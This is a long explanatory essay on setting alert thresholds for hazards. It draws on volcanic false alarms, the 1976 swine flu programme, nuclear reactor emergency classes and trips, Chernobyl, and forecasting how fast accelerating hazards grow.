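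Two or three days later, analysts reported that 40 percent of an ash sample was fresh volcanic glass, which implied that new magma was near the surface. On August 15 the prefect, the senior French official on the island, ordered 73,600 people to leave. About 2,000 refused. The next day, the prefect put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000, which was far more confident than the scientists' evidence could support.

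The glass came from deposits of an eruption around 1530. The volcano produced 26 steam explosions by March 1977 but no magma, and nobody died. The evacuation lasted four to six months and cost about $342 million, or roughly $4,600 per person.

Hincks and colleagues later asked seven volcanologists to judge how strongly each sign pointed to an eruption, using only observations available at the time. For August 31, 1976, their model gave a 40 percent chance of a magmatic eruption and a 50 percent chance of no eruption. The experts could not fully recreate the thinking of 1976, but even half the estimated chance of a magmatic eruption, 20 percent, would have justified leaving if the threshold for evacuating was 10 percent.

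The decision to evacuate was reasonable, but it left lasting resentment. Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015), in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest*, report that some people still consider the evacuation unnecessary, and many believe that officials exaggerated the risk for political reasons. Resentment also came from the experts' public quarrel and from the damage to the town of Basse-Terre, which lost its banana exports to another port, so it is hard to say how much of the distrust came from the false alarm itself, or how many people would refuse to leave next time.

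### Mammoth Lakes, 1982

Even an alert without a call to evacuate did harm at Mammoth Lakes, a ski resort in California. The US Geological Survey (USGS) issued a notice of potential volcanic hazard there on May 28, 1982. According to USGS's *Tilt measurements at Long Valley caldera* (1982), the area had four earthquakes above magnitude 6 in May 1980, followed by further swarms and a broad uplift of the ground. The notice was the lowest level of warning and called only for closer monitoring and sensible preparations, such as an emergency kit. But residents first learned of it from a newspaper story, and many were outraged.

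The Los Angeles Times' *A volcano near Mammoth Lakes didn't erupt in 1982* (2022) describes a collapse in tourism. By local estimates, dozens of businesses closed, about 40 percent of residents (more than 2,000 people) left, and sales fell by as much as 50 percent, according to estate agents. The volcano notice was not the only cause, since earthquakes continued and the United States was in a recession in 1982.

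A more systematic study of three American volcanic regions, summarized in the Society for Risk Analysis' *The Potential Economic Impact of Volcano Alerts* (2021), also found that both low and high alerts did short-term harm to house prices and business. The largest losses were around Mammoth Lakes, in 1982–83 and 1991–97. In the cost-loss rule, C therefore has to include the cost of actions people take on their own initiative as well as those the alert calls for.

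The Survey later changed its criteria and lifted the notice, after earthquakes and ground movement had also decreased. Residents were relieved, and some took the change to mean the danger had gone. Roy Bailey, a Survey geophysicist, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Volcanic Hazard Downgraded at Mammoth* that "the geology hasn't really changed."

Local people broadly accepted that the hazard was real only after more than a decade of meetings and further volcanic unrest. The false alarm had made cooperation harder, but by 2002 the town, the county and the ski area were working with the Survey on the *Response Plan for Volcano Hazards in the Long Valley Caldera* (Hill, Dzurisin and colleagues, 2002).

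### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In February 1976, laboratories identified a new influenza virus in recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. The virus was similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and blood tests showed that it had spread to more than 200 recruits. In March, David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating the whole country, and President Gerald Ford agreed.

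The hurry arose partly because manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilized hens' eggs, had just finished the year's production and were about to slaughter the roosters. Sencer and Millar (2006) recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that once the roosters were gone, production could not have restarted for several months.

The programme had a budget of $137 million and vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, but the virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. Officials stopped the vaccinations on December 16, after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) attributes just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations to the vaccine, which implies about 400 extra cases.

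In the *Reflections* chapter of their official review, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) criticize Sencer for combining two decisions with different deadlines. (Fineberg later led the WHO review.) The government had to decide right away whether to make the vaccine, but it could have waited to decide whether to inject it. They suggest that the government could have stockpiled the vaccine and started vaccinating only after a defined trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

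Neustadt and Fineberg also report that Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the government's senior health official, were proud of refusing to put a number on the chance of a pandemic. Ford therefore had only a "strong possibility" to go on, and no basis for changing course as months passed without another case. When experts will not give probabilities, Neustadt and Fineberg would ask them in advance what evidence would make them change the plan, and what they would change it to.

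Sencer and Millar reply that influenza might have spread faster than health workers could vaccinate. They consider overreaction the better error when lives are at stake. Some state officials who had doubted the programme claimed they could have planned and finished vaccinating within two months of a new outbreak. That is doubtful, because at the programme's actual pace of 4.5 million vaccinations a week, reaching 200 million people would have taken about 44 weeks. A visible outbreak would have sped up vaccination, but perhaps not by the roughly fivefold increase needed to finish in two months.

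The cost-loss rule helps separate these arguments. Neustadt and Fineberg cite an estimate of one vaccine death per two million people, or a little over 20 deaths in all. Counting only deaths, even a 1 percent chance of preventing 10,000 would have outweighed that. But L in the rule should be the extra loss avoided by vaccinating immediately instead of holding the vaccine ready, and nobody at the time worked that out.

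Sencer lost his job, and Neustadt and Fineberg expected the public to accuse the CDC of crying wolf when it next proposed something new. They thought people could die as a result if the agency was right about the next threat. The episode also led to better safety monitoring. According to *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) 2009 Vaccines*, European researchers watched closely for Guillain-Barré syndrome during the 2009 vaccinations because of what had happened in 1976.

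### Do people stop listening?

Storms provide better evidence about the "cry wolf" effect than volcanoes or pandemics, because forecasters issue enough warnings to compare. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They estimated that a similar tornado would kill 12 to 29 percent more people in areas where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher. They inferred from the casualties that fewer people had taken shelter.

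A survey by Trainor and colleagues (2015), *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, looked at behaviour more directly and found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to report protecting themselves. But people's impressions of how often warnings were false bore little relation to the actual rate, so it is unclear how the false alarms affected their behaviour.

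*Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998), a study of coastal residents' responses to two hurricanes in 1996, found little sign of the effect. The difference may be because people can follow a hurricane for days and judge the danger for themselves, while a tornado warning may give them only minutes.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants received advice on whether to salt roads before a possible frost, then made the decision themselves. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed the advice. Telling them the probability of frost made them follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

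The evidence on vaccination is weaker. In France, seasonal flu vaccination fell in most high-risk groups the year after the 2009 pandemic, and *Trends in seasonal influenza vaccine coverage of target groups in France* suggests that controversy over the mass vaccination campaign may be part of the reason. But the pandemic was real, so this is evidence about the effects of a response that seemed excessive, not the effects of a false alarm.

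The studies suggest that false alarms can reduce compliance, by an amount that varies with the hazard. The cost-loss rule can account for this by adding a cost K, for lost trust, to each false alarm. Acting is then worthwhile when P exceeds (C + K)/(L + K). With the figures for Vesuvius and an invented K of 4,000 euros per person, the threshold rises from 10 percent to about 14 percent. Marzocchi and Woo would try to reduce K through public education, so that residents know before a crisis that most evacuations ordered at such a low probability will end without an eruption.

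## What each level requires and who may change it

A threshold such as the 10 percent that Marzocchi and Woo calculated for Vesuvius protects people only if somebody has to act when the probability passes it. If an alert has no assigned action, officials start deciding what to do only after it goes out, which uses up warning time. They also have to weigh the certain losses from acting against an uncertain danger. US nuclear plants avoid much of this problem by setting both the thresholds and the first responses in advance.

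### The four reactor emergency classes

US nuclear plants sort emergencies into four classes. The table combines descriptions from the Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Action Level* and *Nuclear Emergency Classification Levels* from GOHSEP, Louisiana's emergency agency.

| Class | State of the plant | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | A minor event that poses no threat to the public | Plant staff notify emergency officials and watch more closely |
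| Alert | Safety may be reduced, but backup systems still work | Staff go to the emergency centres in case conditions get worse |
| Site area emergency | Major safety functions have failed or probably will; a small release is possible | Outside agencies get ready to protect the public |
| General emergency | Conditions threaten public safety | Authorities will probably tell people to shelter or leave |

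The two lowest classes require no action from the public, so a false alarm does little harm. In 2013, US plants declared 29 unusual events and three alerts but nothing more serious, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47*.

Staff choose the class by comparing conditions at the plant with a list of emergency action levels. The NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025) defines such a level as a "predetermined, site-specific, observable threshold" that places the plant in an emergency class. Staff don't have to estimate the chance of a meltdown or agree on what caused the conditions.

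Under NRC rules, nuclear plant operators have 15 minutes from the first indications to classify the event and declare an emergency. They must notify the state and counties within 15 minutes of the declaration, and the NRC within an hour of it. In a general emergency, the plant also recommends protective action, but state and local authorities decide what the public should do.

Suppose a release will start four hours after the first abnormal reading, and people nearby need two and a half hours to leave. The two 15-minute deadlines use up half an hour, leaving the state one hour to decide and sound the sirens. If plant staff spent that hour debating the class, the last residents would still be on the road when the release began.

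### From a river gauge to an unusual event

The Monticello nuclear plant in Minnesota takes its cooling water from the Mississippi. Under one of its emergency action levels, HU3.6, the plant declares an "unusual event" when the river falls below an elevation of 902.4 feet.

Suppose the gauge reads 902.3 feet at 10:00. The staff find the matching entry and must declare an unusual event by 10:15. If they take the full 15 minutes, they have until 10:30 to notify the state and counties and until 11:15 to notify the NRC. Nobody outside the plant has to take shelter or leave. If the falling river later threatened the plant's cooling, the staff would check whether conditions met the threshold for a higher class.

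PolicyRisk's *NRC Reviews Monticello Nuke Plant Safety Updates* summarizes the plant's proposed change to this level. The level would apply only if the river stayed below 902.4 feet for 60 minutes, so that a brief dip would not start an emergency. If the river stayed low, the declaration would come about 45 minutes later than under the old rule.

That delay is reasonable when the hazard develops slowly and the emergency class requires little action. It would be dangerous if operators could not shut down the reactor and the core was losing its cooling. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Frequently Asked Question* (2026) concerns such a condition, which puts a plant straight into a site area emergency.

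### How Three Mile Island shaped the scheme

The accident at Three Mile Island showed how a lack of clear thresholds can delay an emergency declaration. The reactor tripped at about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, but the plant did not declare a site emergency until nearly 7 a.m. It declared a general emergency about half an hour later.

Two days later, a helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirem an hour directly above a vent. NRC officials had just calculated that a release could produce the same dose rate on the ground, where people lived. They took the measurement as confirmation and recommended an evacuation, which the NRC's chairman did not support. Pennsylvania's governor first advised people within 10 miles to stay indoors, then advised pregnant women and preschool children within 5 miles to leave. Well over 100,000 people left.

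The NRC issued its first guidance on emergency action levels later that year. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny investigated the accident, and on December 7, 1979, the president put FEMA in charge of emergency planning outside the plants, according to federal regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile. In November 1980, the NRC and FEMA published joint criteria for emergency plans, which became the NRC's main standard for judging a plant's action levels.

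Observable thresholds would have given the operators a reason to declare an emergency before they understood the fault, and given the state a clearer idea of what the declaration meant. The thresholds would not have revealed that a valve was stuck open.

### Nevado del Ruiz, 1985

Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano in Colombia, showed warning signs for nearly a year. On September 11, 1985, a steam explosion sent a mudflow 27 kilometres down a valley. On October 7, scientists presented a hazard map showing the town of Armero in the path of mudflows from a larger eruption. But officials had not decided which sign should start an evacuation.

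On November 13, the volcano exploded at about 3 p.m., and ash reached Armero within hours. Emergency officials discussed an evacuation early that evening, but no effective order reached the residents, and local radio told them to stay calm. The main eruption began soon after 9 p.m. and melted part of the ice cap. Mudflows hit Armero more than two hours later. About 23,000 people died, most of them in the town.

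The volcanologist Barry Voight, who later reconstructed the disaster, concluded that the authorities had been unwilling to bear the cost of an early evacuation or a false alarm. The scientists had correctly identified the hazard and its location, but the authorities delayed until it was too late.

Even in the main eruption, officials could have taken the half hour that the reactor rules allow for declaring an emergency and passing on the order, and residents would still have had at least an hour and a half to reach higher ground within walking distance.

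Under the cost-loss rule, that order would have been worthwhile if the chance of a mudflow that night was above about 1 in 11,000. This assumes that a night on high ground cost 50 euros per person, and it uses the 800,000 euros per life from the Vesuvius calculation. Roughly 70 percent of Armero's residents died, so leaving would have avoided an average loss of 560,000 euros per person. The threshold for an evacuation lasting months would have been much higher, so officials could have approved the single night in advance and decided on the longer evacuation separately.

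### Automatic, pre-authorised and case-by-case action

The table compares three ways of turning a warning into action.

| Type of action | Speed | Risk of error | Exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, such as a reactor trip | Seconds | A faulty instrument or a poor setting causes the wrong action, and nobody checks it first | Low when the trip is due, but people can disable it beforehand |
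| Pre-authorised, such as declaring a reactor emergency | Minutes | Staff can misread the plant or the list | Moderate, since staff can point to a rule but can still delay |
| Case by case, such as most volcano evacuations | Hours to weeks | People can misjudge the danger, but can also use evidence that no rule foresaw | High, since someone has to justify the cost personally |

Automatic action suits a hazard that develops faster than people can decide what to do, if engineers understand it well enough to choose the trigger level. It would have been a poor choice at Pinatubo, where scientists had to interpret a sudden drop in gas emissions.

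Case-by-case decisions also make sense when the response must fit local conditions, which is one reason WHO separated its pandemic phases from national action. A government can still authorize some steps in advance, such as opening an emergency centre or testing more patients, which leaves officials more time for major decisions.

### The rod limit at Chernobyl

A limit with an assigned action can still fail if people cannot see that they have crossed it. At Chernobyl in 1986, the rules required operators to keep a reserve of control rods in the core, measured as the equivalent number of fully effective rods, out of 211 installed. Operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue if the reserve fell below 26, and had to shut the reactor down if it fell below 15.

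No alarm or automatic trip enforced either number. The instruments for calculating the reserve were about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). In that report, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised their 1986 account of the disaster and reprinted the findings of a later Soviet commission.

The operators were preparing to test whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps. At 1:06 a.m. on April 25, the reserve was 31 rods. By 7:10 a.m. the recorded figure was 13.2, but the reactor kept running. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that the computer had left out 12 partly inserted rods, so the true reserve was above 15. The Soviet commission agreed that the calculation was unreliable but still counted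 the morning's operation as a violation, though it did not think this violation caused the accident.

That afternoon, the Kiev grid controller asked the plant to postpone the test. The operators began cutting power again at 11:10 p.m., and soon after midnight power fell almost to zero. Xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core, and the operators withdrew more control rods to compensate. Just over a minute before the explosion, the reserve was 8 rods. Nobody in the control room knew this, because investigators calculated it only after the accident, from data on magnetic tape.

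The operators thought the reserve was there to help them spread power evenly through the core. A low reserve also created two dangers. With fewer rods inserted, extra steam raised the power more strongly, which produced more steam. And rods lowered from the very top could briefly increase the reaction. Each had a graphite section below the part that absorbs neutrons, and as the rod came down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the power there rose.

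The Soviet commission cited calculations that an emergency shutdown with a reserve of about 30 rods would quickly suppress the reaction. With 15 rods, it would have little effect in the first six seconds, and with 7, it would increase the reaction for the first eight seconds. At 1:23:40 a.m. on April 26, an operator pressed the emergency button, and three seconds later alarms signaled a runaway rise in power. The IAEA's advisers think the falling rods were probably decisive, but they aren't certain of the exact trigger.

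These figures suggest that an automatic trip at 15 rods would have come too late to leave much margin. The trip would have needed a setting closer to 30, high enough for the rods to work immediately. After the accident, the Soviet authorities raised the minimum reserve to 30 and added a numerical display of it to the control room.

In 1986, the IAEA's advisers largely accepted a Soviet account that blamed the operators for the Chernobyl accident. Six years later, they shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design and the institutions around it. Some of the supposed violations had not broken any rule. For example, the plant's procedures allowed operators to run the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat and to block the automatic shutdown that would have occurred when both turbines stopped. Designers had known since 1983 that inserting the control rods could raise the power, and had proposed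 limiting how many the operators could withdraw completely, but nobody imposed the limit.

The advisers still criticized the operators for changing the test on the spot. When the operators could not reach the planned 700 megawatts, they went ahead at 200. The advisers thought the operators should have stopped while someone evaluated the change. They also wanted a regulator strong and independent enough to resist pressure for production, which the Soviet Union did not have.

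### Who may change a reactor limit

AI companies can change their own thresholds, but a US reactor operator needs the NRC's approval to change a trip setting in its technical specifications, because those specifications are part of its licence. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59) lists eight criteria that the operator must check before many other changes and tests. The operator needs a licence amendment if, for example, the change would increase the likelihood of a known accident more than minimally, create the possibility of a new type of accident, or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material. If it goes ahead without an amendment, it must keep a written evaluation explaining why it did not need one.

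Under this rule, the Chernobyl operators would not have been allowed to run the test at 200 megawatts just because they could not reach 700. But the rule depends on the quality of the safety analysis. The designers had no calculations of how steam affected the reactor below half power, so an evaluation based on their work might have missed the danger. Independent reviewers can help by asking for missing calculations.

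Changing an emergency action level can also take a long time. For Monticello's proposed 60-minute rule, the NRC accepted public comments until March 6, 2025, and requests for a hearing until April 21. The operator of the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania applied to replace its set of action levels in March 2015 and was still sending the NRC further information in January 2016, according to the NRC's letter approving the change. The delay makes it hard to weaken a threshold during a crisis, but it can keep a poor threshold in use.

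In an emergency, US rules let reactor operators depart from a licence condition if they must act immediately to protect the public and no permitted action would be adequate. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure. The exception covers situations the rules did not foresee, but a delayed test is not grounds for using it.

Political decisions can change even the limits that a plant cannot change by itself. An executive order that President Trump signed on May 23, 2025, requires a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations and guidance.

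### Lowering an alert

Officials need rules for lowering an alert as well as for raising one. An alert's costs build up every day it is in force, and each quiet day makes the danger seem smaller. Quiet at a volcano can be misleading, because earthquakes and gas emissions may decline shortly before an eruption.

A sensible rule would name who may lower the alert and what evidence they need. It would also set different thresholds for starting and ending the alert. If Monticello's alert began below 902.4 feet and ended as soon as the river rose above that height, small waves could switch it on and off all day. The plant could instead wait until the river had stayed above 903 feet for six hours. (These figures are invented.) The extra wait would cost little at the lowest class but could cost millions during an evacuation. Officials would then need to weigh that cost against the chance that the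 danger returns before people can leave again.

People can also lower an alert by redefining it, as the US Geological Survey partly did at Mammoth Lakes. An agency that changes a threshold during an alert can reduce confusion by publishing the alert level under both the old and new criteria, to show how much of the change comes from the hazard.

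## Keeping enough warning time when a hazard accelerates

The 60-minute wait proposed for the Monticello nuclear plant adds little risk because a river's level falls slowly. An epidemic or a nuclear chain reaction grows in proportion to its size, so a delay multiplies the hazard. The alert level for such hazards has to be much further below the danger point to leave enough warning time.

### Steady doubling

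Suppose daily new cases in an epidemic double every 3 days and the response takes 10 days: 2 to test patients and report the results, 3 for officials to decide on and carry out school closures, and 5 for the drop in infections to reduce the number of new patients. Cases double three and a third times in those 10 days, so they grow about tenfold (2^(10/3) ≈ 10.1) before the measures make a difference. If hospitals can cope with 10,000 new cases a day, the alert level has to be about 1,000 a day.

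The general formula is:

alert level = danger point × 2^(−response time / doubling time)

When a river rises at a constant speed, the alert can be set a fixed number of feet below the danger point, but when a hazard keeps doubling, the warning time depends on the ratio between the danger point and the alert level. If daily cases double every three days and the danger point is 10,000 cases a day, an alert at 5,000 gives only three days' warning. Lowering the alert from 1,000 to 500 adds another three days but causes more false alarms from outbreaks that would have died out.

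Errors in the estimates can also reduce the warning time. If laboratories find only half the cases, the alert comes one doubling, or three days, late. An error in the doubling time can be more serious. If cases double every 2 days instead of 3, they grow 32-fold in ten days, and the alert has to be set at about 310 cases. A cautious planner would therefore use the shortest plausible doubling time.

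Confirmed H1N1 cases doubled about every 5.6 days on average between WHO's declarations of phases 5 and 6 in 2009, though wider testing probably explains some of the rise. At that rate, an outbreak would grow by about 60 percent in the four days between the laboratory match and phase 4, but more than a thousandfold in the two months that the virus had already been circulating.

### Doublings that get shorter

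The formula fails if the doubling time keeps shrinking. Suppose the next doubling takes 10 days and each later one takes 80 percent as long as the one before it (8 days, 6.4 days, 5.1 days and so on). If all future doublings take S days in total, those after the first take 0.8S days, so S = 10 + 0.8S and S = 50. In general, if the next doubling takes time D and each later one takes a fraction r of the time of the one before it, the total is D/(1 − r).

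All the doublings between the alert and the danger point fit into those 50 days, however many there are. A thousandfold increase takes about 45 days and a millionfold increase about 49. A lower alert level would be reached earlier, but the time left would still be finite.

The table puts the danger point ten doublings away and compares this hazard with one that doubles every 10 days throughout.

| Alert level as a share of the danger point | Warning time with steady doubling | Warning time with shrinking doublings |
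|---|---|---|
| 1/1,024 | 100 days | 44.6 days |
| 1/128 | 70 days | 20.2 days |
| 1/32 | 50 days | 11.0 days |
| 1/4 | 20 days | 3.0 days |
| 1/2 | 10 days | 1.3 days |

Officials who need 20 days of warning and have measured a 10-day doubling time would set the alert at a quarter of the danger point if they assumed that the doubling time would stay constant. If the doublings were in fact getting shorter, they would get only three days. To get 20, they would have to set the alert at 1/128 of the danger point, where the hazard may be hard to detect. They would also have to notice that the doublings were getting shorter, which takes time because the first three last 24 days.

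Nothing grows to infinity. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, and rock eventually breaks. The 50 days are a deadline only if the pattern continues. Whether the pattern would continue is also the uncertain part of the feared feedback in automated AI research.

### How delayed neutrons slow a chain reaction

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the size of one generation of neutrons divided by the size of the one before. The power is steady when k is 1, while a k of 1.0025 makes each generation 0.25 percent larger than the last.

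How quickly the power rises depends on how long a generation takes. More than 99 percent of the neutrons are prompt, meaning they are released at the moment of fission, and a prompt generation lasts about 0.00005 seconds. The rest, 0.65 percent for uranium-235, are delayed because they come from fragments of split nuclei that decay later, after 12.5 seconds on average. *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993), a training handbook from the US Department of Energy (DOE), calculates that these delayed neutrons lengthen the average generation to 0.0813 seconds, about 1,600 times as long as a prompt one.

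Suppose k is 1.0025. With prompt neutrons alone, the power would double every 0.014 seconds and grow by a factor of about 5 × 10^21 in one second. DOE's companion volume *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993) calculates that in a reactor with a delayed neutron fraction of 0.7 percent, the power takes 18.1 seconds to grow by a factor of e (about 2.718), which means it doubles every 12.5 seconds. After an initial jump, the power rises by less than 6 percent in a second.

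If the control rods need two seconds to stop the rise, the doubling formula gives a trip setting of about 90 percent of the danger point. Without delayed neutrons, the setting would have to be 2^(−144) of the danger point, which is far less than a single neutron.

Reactor power normally changes even more slowly. IAEA's *Reactor Shutdown Systems*, a course on the Canadian CANDU reactor design, gives about 100 seconds as a typical time for power to grow by a factor of e, so power takes more than a minute to double.

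### Prompt criticality

Delayed neutrons slow the reaction only while it depends on them, which it does until k exceeds 1 by the delayed fraction. At that point, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction, and the reactor is prompt critical.

In an example from the IAEA, the excess is 0.012, about 1.7 times the delayed fraction. Prompt neutrons would then determine the growth rate, and power would grow sevenfold in a hundredth of a second and almost 500-millionfold in a tenth of a second. A real reactor would damage itself long before its power rose that far. DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) puts the possible rise in power at several thousand percent in less than a second.

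A reactor's power rises much faster as it approaches prompt criticality. By DOE's approximate formula, power doubles every 42 seconds with an excess reactivity of 0.001, but every 3 seconds with an excess of 0.005. Operators therefore have to keep the excess well below the delayed neutron fraction at any power level. This limits how fast power can grow, which leaves enough time for a trip to shut down the reactor.

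Engineers measure the excess in "dollars", with one dollar equal to the delayed fraction, so a reactor at 20 cents is a fifth of the way to prompt criticality. In a reactor fueled with low-enriched uranium and cooled by ordinary water, the delayed fraction can fall from 0.70 to 0.55 percent as the fuel ages, because uranium-235 burns up and plutonium builds up. An excess that was safe with fresh fuel is then closer to prompt criticality.

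### Negative feedback in the core

Designers also make the core resist a rise in power. As the fuel gets hotter, its nuclei move faster, and uranium-238 captures neutrons over a wider range of energies. That leaves fewer neutrons to split uranium-235. This feedback, called the Doppler effect, needs no instruments and begins as soon as the fuel heats up. At Chernobyl, by contrast, more steam in the core increased the power.

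The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*, written for a pressurized water reactor, describes a simulation of a fault that pulls control rods out while the reactor is at a billionth of full power. The Doppler effect limits the power during the delay before the safety system responds. Even with the fastest possible withdrawal and an unusually weak Doppler effect, the simulated fuel stayed below its melting point.

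Some accidents happen too fast for an earlier trip to help much. NRC's *Issue 90* gives the example of a rod ejection, in which a mechanical failure lets the reactor's pressure shoot a control rod out of the core. The Doppler effect then has to limit the first surge of power before the other rods can fall.

### Trips on the rate of change

A trip that shuts a reactor down at a fixed power does not account for how fast the power is rising. CANDU reactors therefore have a second trip, which shuts the reactor down when power grows by 10 percent a second, a doubling time of about 7 seconds. If a fault started at a thousandth of full power and the power doubled every 7 seconds, the reactor would take about 70 seconds to reach full power. The fixed-power trip would not act before then, while the rate trip would act near the start.

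CANDU reactors also have a lower alert level for the rate of power growth. According to *CANDU Safety* (2001), when power grows by 3.3 percent a second, computers drop absorbing rods into the core to reduce power quickly, which may avoid a full trip.

A reactor needs trips on level as well as on rate, because a slow rise can reach a dangerous power without setting off a trip on rate. In the EPR analysis, when the reactor is at power, the trip on rate stops the fastest rises, and trips on quantities such as power and pressure stop the slower ones.

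A single trip setting could also account for both the power level and its rate of change. In *Variable ROP Setpoints Remove Random Epistemic Detector Error*, Laratta (2013) objects that the fixed overpower settings in CANDU reactors assume a slow rise. He proposes settings that adjust automatically to the detector readings and how fast they are changing. The doubling formula shows why this could help. If the response takes two seconds, the trip should be at 87 percent of the danger point when power doubles every 10 seconds, but at 50 percent when it doubles every 2 seconds.

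The drawback of basing an alert on a rate is that small measurement errors matter more, because instruments calculate the rate from the difference between readings. If two readings taken a second apart can each be wrong by 1 percent, steady power can seem to rise by 2 percent a second, more than halfway to the 3.3 percent that makes a CANDU reactor cut its power.

This problem occurred at the Bruce A plant in Ontario, where the rate signals fluctuated randomly while the power was steady. *Thermal gradients caused by the CANDU® moderator circulation* (Mohindra, Vartolomei and Scharfenberg, 2008) traced the fluctuations to cool water mixing with warmer water near the detectors. Welding equipment and refuelling can also disturb the signals, according to the IAEA course. Averaging the signals over a longer period would smooth them but slow the response. CANDU reactors instead trip only when two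 of three channels signal.

### The failure forecast method

When operators start up a reactor, they can predict the point at which the chain reaction will sustain itself (k = 1). With a neutron source in place, the neutron count rises as they withdraw the control rods, and in theory it would become infinite at that point. They plot the inverse of the count, which would fall to zero there. In DOE's example, the count is 50 a second at first, 120 after 8 inches of withdrawal and 192 after 10 inches. Dividing the starting count by each of these gives 1, 0.42 and 0.26. Extending the line to zero puts the self-sustaining point at about 13 inches.

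Volcanologists use the same idea to forecast when rock will break. The failure forecast method comes from a 1988 paper by Barry Voight, who also reconstructed the disaster at Armero. As rock cracks, the rest has to carry more of the load, so it cracks faster. Voight proposed that the rate of a warning signal, such as earthquakes per day, increases according to this equation:

acceleration = K × rate^α

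K is a constant and α is usually between 1 and 2. In the common case where α is 2, the inverse of the rate falls by K every day, so its graph is a straight line. The forecast failure time is the day the line reaches zero.

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Day | Earthquakes per day | Inverse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 16.7 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 25 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 50 | 0.02 |

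The inverse of the daily count falls by 0.02 every ten days, so it will reach zero on day 50. A volcanologist could see this by day 20, when the daily count has risen by only two thirds. The first three doublings take 25, 12.5 and 6.25 days. Each takes half as long as the one before, so this is the shrinking series with r equal to one half.

Real counts are noisier. If earthquakes happen at random around an average of 25 a day, the observatory will count 20 or fewer on nearly one day in five. With a standard line fit to the first four points, a count of 20 on day 30 would move the forecast from day 50 to about day 58. Reactor operators can stop withdrawing the rods and wait for a better reading, but volcanologists cannot stop the volcano's activity while they collect more data.

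Even a perfect fit gives the failure time only if the trend continues. *Data analysis of the unsteadily accelerating GPS and seismic records* makes this point about Campi Flegrei, where the unrest has sped up unevenly. The rock may also fail before the rate becomes infinite, so *Seismic background level (SBL) growth can reveal slowly developing long-term eruption precursors* treats the forecast date as an upper limit.

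### How well the forecasts have worked

Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011), in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*, tested the method on 200 simulated signals that all led to failure on day 1,000. In the last third of the period, the method forecast failure too early every time. Taking the inverse of the rates distorts their random errors, so standard line fitting no longer works properly. They got better results by fitting a curve to the rates themselves.

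Both approaches gave dates that were too early when applied to the earthquakes before Etna's eruption in September 1989, and the standard method routinely forecast a failure time that had already passed. Officials cannot plan an evacuation around a date in the past, although an early date is safer than a late one.

A larger test covered 64 periods of unrest before eruptions at Colima in Mexico, Piton de la Fournaise on the island of Réunion, and Merapi in Indonesia. Boué, Lesage and colleagues (2016), in *Performance of the ‘material Failure Forecast Method’ in real-time situations*, found 62 percent of these periods suitable for the method. The method successfully forecast half of the 64 eruptions when it used the complete data, but 36 percent, or about 23, in real time.

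The researchers also defined criteria for when to trust a real-time forecast, and 83 percent of the forecasts that met them were successful. If all 23 successful forecasts met the criteria, about five failed forecasts did too. Officials deciding whether to evacuate need to know how likely accelerating unrest is to lead to an eruption. The 83 percent does not measure this, because every period in the test ended in an eruption.

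The type of rock matters too. Vasseur, Wadsworth and colleagues (2015) tested samples with different amounts of gas bubbles in the laboratory, and reported in *Heterogeneity* that forecasts of failure were far more accurate for the less uniform samples. Bubbles give cracks many places to start, so damage can build up gradually, whereas a uniform material can break with little warning.

Simpler alarms based on rate have a mixed record. *Predictability of volcano eruption* (Grasso and Zaliapin, 2004) tested a rule on 15 past eruptions of a volcano with runny lava. The rule started a five-day alarm when the number of earthquakes, averaged over five days, was high enough. It caught 65 percent of the eruptions with alarms in force less than 20 percent of the time. Random alarms in force for as long would have caught about 20 percent, so the rule was informative, but it also gave many false alarms.

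Automatic alarms for the last stage before an eruption do better. At Piton de la Fournaise, the Jerk system has given between a few minutes and eight hours of warning, according to Sciworthy, a science news site. It would have gone off for about 42 of the volcano's 48 eruptions between 1998 and 2023. At Etna, *Energy threshold changes in volcanic activity at Mt. Etna (Italy)* describes a tremor-based alarm tested on 33 lava fountains in 2021. The alarm came about 40 minutes before the observatory's reports on average, and was late twice, by five minutes each time. Raising the threshold slightly cut the average lead to about 35 minutes.

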